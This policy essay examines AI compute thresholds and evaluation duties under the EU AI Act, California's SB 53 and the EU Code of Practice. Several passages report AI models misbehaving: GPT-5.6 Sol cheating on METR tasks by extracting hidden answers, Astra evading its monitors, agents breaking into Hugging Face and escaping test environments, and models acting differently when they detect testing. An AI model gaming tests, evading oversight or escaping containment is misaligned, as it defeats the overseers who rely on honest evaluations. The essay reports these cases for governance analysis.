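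If trimming training compute is so easy, some developers near a threshold may be doing it. Economists look for this behaviour by testing for bunching, an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff. For example, taxpayers sometimes bunch just below the income at which a higher rate begins. No published study appears to have tested for bunching below either 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

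The closest evidence is about models above the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast more than a hundred above it by the end of 2028. Developers are evidently not treating 10^25 as a limit, but some could still be stopping just below it.

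It would be difficult to test properly whether developers keep models just below the threshold. A test might compare the number of models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP with the number between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, so the second group would probably have contained only a few. Public estimates of training compute are also too rough to place a model reliably in either group.

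The Commission could check better than outside researchers whether an unusual number of models fall just below 10^25. A developer just below the threshold files no notice, but the Commission can ask most developers of general-purpose models for technical documentation, which has to describe how they trained the model. Open-source models below the threshold are exempt.

### Closing the gaps

Counting compute cumulatively has already closed off the easiest ways to stay below a threshold. The *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects that developers can't technically isolate the compute used for the synthetic part of a dataset. This is a fair point about text collected from the web, much of which may come from other companies' models. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible data, and a developer that generates its own private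 data should know which chips it used and for how long.

Cumulative counting still doesn't capture the savings. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose a separate correction for each technique:

| Technique | Proposed correction | A threshold of 10^26 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | 10^26 |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover every student whose teacher is above it | 10^25 |
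| Model expansion | Halve the threshold, or divide it by five to be cautious | 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25 |
| Extra compute at use | Add the training compute that would have brought the same improvement | 10^26 |

These corrections are much like risk weights because each is an estimate of how much a category of model differs from the standard one. Pistillo and Villalobos say the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure these savings. A developer that used several techniques would also need to know how to combine the corrections. Adding them would make the count much less simple and give developers new numbers to dispute.

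A lower threshold for every model would be simpler but would cause more false alarms. Fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations by the end of 2024, though the number has presumably grown since.

Legislators could also add an anti-avoidance clause. In tax law, such clauses let an authority disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to get around a rule. Purpose would be hard to prove for AI models, because a company accused of distilling a model to avoid the law can truthfully reply that small models are cheaper to run. Rules about affiliates and work done on another company's behalf are easier to enforce, since they depend on how the companies are related, not on their motives.

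Harned notes that a distilled student model might still fall under the EU's AI Act because of its abilities. But according to the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, developers have to notify the Commission only because of a model's compute or because they modified a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have to find out about other models' abilities and designate those models itself.

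The developer's duties then start when the Commission informs it of the decision. A developer that crosses the threshold and hides it owes the duties as soon as it crosses, and risks a fine. Staying lawfully below the threshold is therefore fairly safe for the developer, which at worst takes on the duties late. For a downloadable model, the duties could then come too late to serve their purpose, because people will already have copies.

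An entity-based test gives a company less reason to shrink its training runs, but only if meeting that test is enough to bring the company under the law. SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company with very high revenue can avoid the law by keeping every model below that threshold.

Developers can also shift risk outside a test based on research spending. A company that trains smaller models and lets them reason for longer moves some of its computing spending from research to serving customers, which the test does not count. Counting all spending on AI computing would close that gap, but it would also cover businesses that only run other developers' models.

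## How quickly a fixed compute number goes out of date

A compute threshold goes out of date even if nobody tries to avoid it. Developers train with more compute every year, so more and more models cross a fixed threshold, including many that are no longer remarkable. That is a reason to raise it. But better methods and data also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

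Growth in training runs is the easier of the two to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, or tenfold every 17 months. When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, only a handful of models had used that much. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and couldn't rule out another 22.

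### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes this long:

Years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(r)

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1, years. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25, which is no longer above the EU threshold and is far below the American ones.

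Nobody knows r precisely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and the highest from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates r at 6.

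| Source | Fall in compute per year | From 10^26 to 10^25 | Uncertainty, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1- to 50-fold |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months | 2- to 200-fold, around a best guess of 20 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three. Across the confidence interval, a tenfold fall could take from 15 months to four years. The wider range in the table comes from a later calculation with updated data. The study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training and ends before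 the first reasoning models.

The sixfold estimate puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale and then assumes a simple relationship:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, because Meta trained each family with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold, each year. But each family had only four models, and the results varied between families. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly reduction, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold reduction, which the researchers distrust but found no strong reason to drop.

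MIRI's figure comes from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. Averaging the slopes with weights chosen by judgement gave 60-fold, while the median slope gave 16-fold. Lines fitted to only a few models can produce absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

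A rate of 60-fold a year also can't have held for long at every level of ability. If it had held for the three years since December 2023, matching a 10^25 model from that month would now take about 5 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 chip at 40% utilisation can perform that many in about a day and a half, and no developer has reported matching such a model with close to that little compute.

The Epoch AI post, whose author contributed to some of these estimates, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At the best-guess rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in one year, though that fall could take as little as seven months or more than three years. Legislators should distrust anyone who claims to know the rate, but they can reasonably conclude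 that it is fast enough to matter within one parliamentary term.

How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date also depends on how the law counts compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimate because their own training compute explains little about how they got their abilities. But EU rules exempt the teacher model's training compute, so a distilled model counts as using little compute. The EU threshold may therefore go out of date faster than this estimate suggests.

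This arithmetic assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which is probably wrong. The threefold rate implies a saving of about 22,000-fold over a decade, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the saving could be only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations. Most of the measured gains at larger scales came from the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and training data. The paper's experiments were tiny, however, and its results for large models are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also argues that progress has largely favoured big runs. This hardly weakens the concern that a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations will go out of date over the next few years, because runs of that size are big. It does give some reason to doubt that the compute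 needed for frontier abilities will keep falling at the same pace until anyone can train models with those abilities at home.

### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, they built scenarios for how each year's releases would be spread over different amounts of training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, both with 90% confidence. They also expect each year to add more such models than the year before.

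Lawyers writing about the American thresholds often quote another forecast, of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These numbers come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), where they are the median of three scenarios:

| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
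| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI first projected the largest training run in each year from spending on chips, their price and performance, and the length of the run. It then estimated the sizes of each year's other models from how models were distributed below the largest one between 2010 and 2024, and counted those above the threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and needs a $200bn computing cluster by 2030. Epoch AI first assumed $300bn but lowered the figure because the electricity demand looked unreasonable.

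The two forecasts roughly agree, but they use the same database, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Both also depend on training runs continuing to grow. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, and according to the more recent Epoch AI post, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If that continues, the forecasts are too high. They are hard to check so far. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list gave figures above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have since disclosed too little for outsiders to keep count.

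These totals also differ from the workload a regulator would face. They are cumulative, so they include models that developers have withdrawn, and several models may come from the same company. But Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because one builds on the other, and it leaves out models that aren't notable. That omission matters little near the frontier but a lot at lower compute levels. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, and fewer than half of them were notable.

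### Raise the number or lower it?

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 operations when the largest training run is that size. If runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, then three years later the largest run takes 1.25 × 10^28 operations, while matching the model that first reached the threshold takes only 3.7 × 10^24. The legislature would have to raise the threshold 125-fold to keep regulating only the most advanced models, or lower it 27-fold to keep regulating every model as capable as that first one. Those two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

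Erben and colleagues recommend moving the threshold with the frontier so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and think it becomes too difficult to track a fixed level of capability as efficiency improves. The AI Act's own test supports this approach, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. Moving the threshold makes sense if new dangers appear first at the frontier and society has time to prepare before they spread.

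*The Closing Window* focuses on catastrophically dangerous models, which remain dangerous when better ones appear. If developers can train such a model below the threshold, the threshold has to come down. The paper concedes that this approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one.

No single compute number can serve both purposes for long, so a law that aims at both needs a second trigger, such as the Commission's power to designate a model by its capabilities.

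### Who can change the number

The federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make its threshold of 10^26 operations slow to change. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which, much like ordinary legislation, takes a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature. Developers would have plenty of warning, and voters would know whom to hold responsible. But over the two years of one Congress, the compute needed for a given ability falls ninefold if it drops threefold a year, and 36-fold if it drops sixfold a year.

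California also leaves the decision to elected politicians, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the definitions in SB 53. The legislature can ignore the advice. If it acts, a new law normally takes effect the following January, so even a prompt response takes about a year. That delay is tolerable if efficiency improves threefold a year, but if it improves tenfold, the threshold will be out of date by a factor of ten.

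The EU has given its executive, the Commission, more power. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as possible reasons, though these can justify changes in opposite directions. The Commission adopts the change itself through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. They can block a new number but can't substitute their own, so the procedure is faster but somewhat less accountable. It also gives developers somewhat less certainty, since the threshold could change while they are planning a training run.

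So far the Commission has made little use of that speed. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). An internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi, although experts and governments had urged one. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 mainly delay and adjust the rules for high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* mentions no new threshold. The EU therefore appears not to have changed the threshold.

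One reason for the delay may be that any new number would benefit some firms. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French developer Mistral, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would remove the presumption that it poses systemic risk. An official who can change the number quickly can also expect a lot of lobbying about it.

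A relative threshold would avoid these decisions. It could cover, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. An agency could plan its staffing around that number.

If the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest training run, developers couldn't tell in advance whether the law would apply to them, because that would depend on what their rivals did. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the highest figure on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both at about 3.8 × 10^25, would then have fallen outside the law because of a decision made at xAI, and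 no public official would have had to defend the change. The rule also depends on a reliable figure for the largest run, and it makes the problem of efficient models worse because the threshold can only rise.

A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by having the regulator collect the figures confidentially and announce the threshold once a year, much as many countries adjust tax bands for inflation. Developers would have a fixed number for twelve months, and the regulator would have to publish the formula behind it. The adjustment would still follow only the frontier, so keeping older dangerous abilities in scope would take a separate decision, and someone would have to be responsible for making it.

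## How detailed evaluation and risk-management duties work and fail

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI details the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

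The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes at length the process a developer must follow, but lets the developer set most of the standards.

### One model's route through the Code

Suppose a developer is training a model that will probably be very good at finding flaws in software. The developer has to adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The developer chooses when to run quick tests during the model's life, for example after a certain amount of training compute, and has to state those points in the framework.

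Next the developer identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer also has to consider other dangers, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and decide which of them count as systemic. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

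The developer then sets capability tiers. For each of the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the model has not reached. In this case the first tier might be "helps a skilled attacker work faster", and the second "finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own". The framework must describe the safeguards that each tier would require and state when the developer expects to reach the next one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that tiers are useful because people have to decide how much risk they will accept, and because stronger precautions begin at a definite point. Under the Code, the developer chooses that point.

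The developer must then evaluate the model, trying at least as hard to bring out its abilities as the attackers in its scenarios would. This usually means testing a version with few or no safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. This outside-testing requirement is stricter than most American law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, outside evaluation is optional under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, though Illinois requires it.

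The developer uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The developer adds a safety margin for possible mistakes, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or restrict the release, for example to customers it has checked. It must then repeat the assessment. It must also protect the model from thieves, including a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1m to spend.

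By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. The report contains the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends a shorter one first. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, so it may receive the model's first full risk assessment after customers have started using the model.

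The developer must then keep looking for signs of misuse and, for its most capable models, normally update the report at least every six months. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The developer therefore makes nearly every decision. The Code does restrict the developer by requiring it to set the tiers and safeguards before it sees the final results, and then to explain its decisions to an official who can compare the results with what it set. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model must argue against its own earlier document or rewrite it.

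### A capability tier in use: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how tiers work in practice. The company's *Preparedness Framework* for safety has two tiers, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

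A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to do so. The strongest evidence came from expert-led tests. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

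OpenAI released Astra two days later. Reaching the top tier had delayed parts of the model's development and release and changed the conditions of access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted its saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which Astra used tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The company also paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules.

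A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and more defenders were to get access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the time when OpenAI tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other filters and on monitoring for the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

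Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the precautions may wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but tasks sent to Astra through the API stop. The monitoring can also fail. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to do so during certain sabotage tasks.

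A compute threshold might have led OpenAI to take precautions, but it could not have shown that the danger lay in one kind of ability, which the company could withhold from most customers while selling them the rest. However, the tier's definition leaves a lot to judgement, since OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected. The company also wrote the definition, organised the tests and then decided that its safeguards were good enough.

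### Banks and developers as judges of their own risk

Banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models have the same conflict of interest as AI developers that assess their own systems. A low estimate of risk lets a bank borrow more against the same capital and lets a developer release sooner with fewer safeguards. Both also know more than their supervisors do. Brundage and colleagues describe such self-assessment as companies "checking their own homework", and argue that other industries' records give outsiders good reason to be sceptical.

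A bank or an AI developer can produce a low risk estimate without lying. A bank can estimate its losses from a calm period. A developer can give the model too little time or poor tools during testing, or stop after a few attempts have failed. Each choice can look reasonable on its own, which makes the bias hard to prove.

OpenAI gave its own model, Astra, the highest possible rating and accepted some delay and expense as a result, which is evidence against the most cynical version of this argument. But a developer advertises its model by announcing that it is exceptionally capable, while a bank gains nothing by announcing that its loans are dangerous. The incentive to report a low risk may be weaker for AI developers than for banks, at least for abilities that customers want. It is probably stronger for faults that nobody would pay for, such as a tendency to deceive users.

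Bank supervisors could also give several banks the same hypothetical portfolio and compare the results, a check that AI regulators mostly lack. Because the portfolio was the same, any difference had to come from the banks' models. If nine banks calculated risk-weighted assets of about $50bn and the tenth calculated $30bn, the supervisor would know which bank to question, even without knowing the right answer.

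The equivalent for AI would be several evaluators testing the same model for the same danger. There have been some steps towards this. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how differences in method affect results, but they looked at general skills such as academic knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. Neither exercise compared how developers decide that a model has reached a dangerous tier. Under the Code, the AI Office will often receive an internal and an external evaluation of the same model, so it could at least compare them.

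### Three results from one set of tests

Such comparisons matter because the choice of method can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its "50% time horizon" (METR, 2026). This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

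Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
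| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

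METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The right way to score cheating also depends on the purpose of the test. Cheating should count as failure if the test is meant to show whether Sol can do ordinary programming work honestly, but an evaluator worried about cyberattacks might count it as success. Exploiting a software bug to get around a test's rules is close to the ability that evaluator fears. A regulation that required only that developers measure the time horizon would let them choose how to score cheating.

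METR still said it did not believe that Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement, or that Sol's abilities in software and research were far ahead of other leading models. But it based this on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, and could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR deserves credit for publishing all three figures, since a less careful evaluator could have published only the first.

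METR could watch the AI model attempt each task and still not know what to conclude from the attempt. This problem differed from that of the banks, whose models were weakened by a shortage of data.

### Tests that stop working

Even a well-designed test is useful only for a short time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Once a model gets every question right, researchers call the test saturated, because it can't measure how much more that model could do or whether the next one is better.

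A perfect score may also mean that the model had seen the answers. ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, and OpenAI was concerned that information about them had entered the training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. But the new version will also go out of date, because later models will learn from text that discusses those 20 flaws.

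OpenAI has retired two of its tests of whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack a model, because recent models do too well on them. In a related test, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the developer's instructions.

The Code avoids the worst of this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations without naming a particular test, so developers have to replace a test when better ones appear. If legislators had written ExploitBench into law with a pass mark, developers would now be running a test that can no longer distinguish between their best models. The drawback of the Code's flexibility is that the developer picks the replacement. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases, but a test can lose its value within months.

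Saturated benchmarks could also weaken one of the Code's shortcuts. A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. If both models score 100%, the new one meets that condition even if it is much more dangerous. The Code partly guards against this by requiring that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the developer know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A developer acting in good faith would notice that a saturated benchmark can't show that the new model is as safe, but the regulator can't count on every developer to look for the difference.

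Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Harm before release

Most of the Code's heaviest duties are due at release, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before then. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, that an unreleased model also played a key role, and that OpenAI didn't find out for a week. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of several leading developers after their models escaped from supposedly closed environments during testing.

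OpenAI's tiers gave little protection here. Its framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face had that rating. The first model to get it was Astra, which wasn't involved. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was using for its public products would have prevented the attack. After the incident, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It is also rewriting the framework.

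The Code does better than a rule that starts only at release, because its duties to run quick tests, keep the model secure and report serious incidents apply throughout a model's life. It also specifically mentions isolated environments that stop a model from escaping. But the full risk assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased model that took part in the attack, so that model would never have needed one.

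The incident deadline has a similar gap. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. A developer that took a week to notice, as OpenAI did, could file its first report about 12 days after the breach and still be on time.

Detailed testing can also add to the danger it is meant to measure. To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to remove its safeguards, give it good tools and ask it to carry out attacks. The Code requires developers to give evaluators access to such versions of a model where appropriate. A thorough cyber evaluation is therefore one of the riskiest things a developer can do with a model, and it takes place before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Rules that require better testing should first require a secure place to do it. A compute trigger that applies before training could help, since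 the developer would know in time to prepare one.

### Why the detail is still necessary

Regulators can use compute to identify large models, but not to predict what those models will do. OpenAI set up tests, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model given a very hard task could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did. A regulator that ranked them by capability would have judged Astra more dangerous in every respect, and a count of training operations would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

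Small models also need evaluations, because the Commission needs some evidence that a model is dangerous before designating it below the compute threshold, and a model's small size suggests that it isn't. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) rank the available measures by accuracy and cost, from training compute through general benchmarks to tests for dangerous abilities. They would use compute to set only the minimum level of precaution. Test results could then justify stricter precautions for a small model, and low compute would never be grounds for relaxing the precautions on a dangerous one.

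Toh and Jain also point out that evaluations are limited because people can change a model once they download it, and the changed copy may behave nothing like the one the developer tested. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model, for less than $200. A downloadable model's performance without its safeguards is therefore the result that matters. The Code requires developers to check whether their safeguards withstand this kind of tampering.

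Evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. When Astra broke into a well-protected browser, it demonstrated that it had the ability. If it had failed, it might have lacked the ability, or the testers might have given it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card a week after release, noting that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Heim and Koessler argue for a low compute threshold on the assumption that evaluations can later clear the harmless models it catches. Evaluations can do this, but how convincing the results are depends on how hard the testers tried to show that the models were dangerous.

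## Whether a compute threshold acts as a backstop

A bank has to meet both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio. The leverage ratio is a backstop because it can constrain a bank when the risk-weighted ratio fails to.

Most compute thresholds work more like a gate than a backstop. The detailed duties apply only to models that reach the threshold, so a developer whose model stays below it never has to evaluate that model. If the threshold wrongly exempts a model, there may be no evaluation to correct the mistake.

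### What a gate misses

Suppose, with invented figures, that a threshold misses 10 of every 100 dangerous models, that evaluations miss 20%, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. If the threshold is a gate, so that only models above it are evaluated, the evaluators see 90 of the dangerous models and recognise 72, and the other 28 escape safeguards. If every model faces both checks and either one is enough to bring in safeguards, the threshold catches 90 and the evaluators catch 8 of the remaining 10, so only 2 escape.

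Evaluation alone would miss 20 dangerous models, so using the threshold as a gate in front of it makes the system worse at finding them. The gate's purpose is to save work and avoid false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless models, 50 of them above the threshold, and evaluators wrongly see danger in 10% of the harmless models they test. With the gate, they test 50 harmless models and restrict five by mistake. If every model instead faces both checks, and failing either one leads to restrictions, evaluators also have to test the other 950, and 145 harmless models are restricted: all 50 above the threshold and 95 of the rest. A bank can calculate its second ratio with little extra work, from much the same accounts as the first, but a serious evaluation of an AI model can take a month of expert work.

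In practice, a compute threshold and capability evaluations probably miss some of the same models. A small model that gets its ability from reasoning at length stays below a training-compute threshold, and an evaluator who gives it too little time to reason will also underrate it. Evaluators may also test a model less thoroughly because it is small. Bank regulation has a similar problem. The risk-weighted capital ratio and the leverage ratio both start from the bank's capital, so a bank that is slow to recognize its losses looks healthier than it is on both.

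| Of the 10 dangerous models below the threshold, evaluators would also miss | Escape with a gate | Escape if either check is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (unrelated mistakes) | 28 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |

Overlap therefore removes much of the advantage of a second check, though even in the worst case half as many models escape as with a gate. The overlap could also be smaller than expected by chance. If larger models are better at noticing tests and hiding their abilities, evaluations will fail mostly above the threshold, where the compute count has already identified the model.

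### DeepSeek's models below the line

A compute threshold can miss models with known safety weaknesses. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Yet CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety training.

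DeepSeek's V3, the base of its best-known models, was below both California's compute threshold and the EU's. The company reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's, not counting any later training or private synthetic data. DeepSeek's newer models may have used more.

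CAISI's result concerns the models' safeguards, so it doesn't prove that the threshold missed a dangerous model. How much weak safeguards matter depends on what the model can do without them. But a finding like this should at least lead someone to ask what the model can do, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to ask. CAISI tested the models without a threshold requiring it, so in a sense the second check did take place. It had no consequences under SB 53, which has no way to cover a model below 10^26 operations, however badly it performs.

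### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

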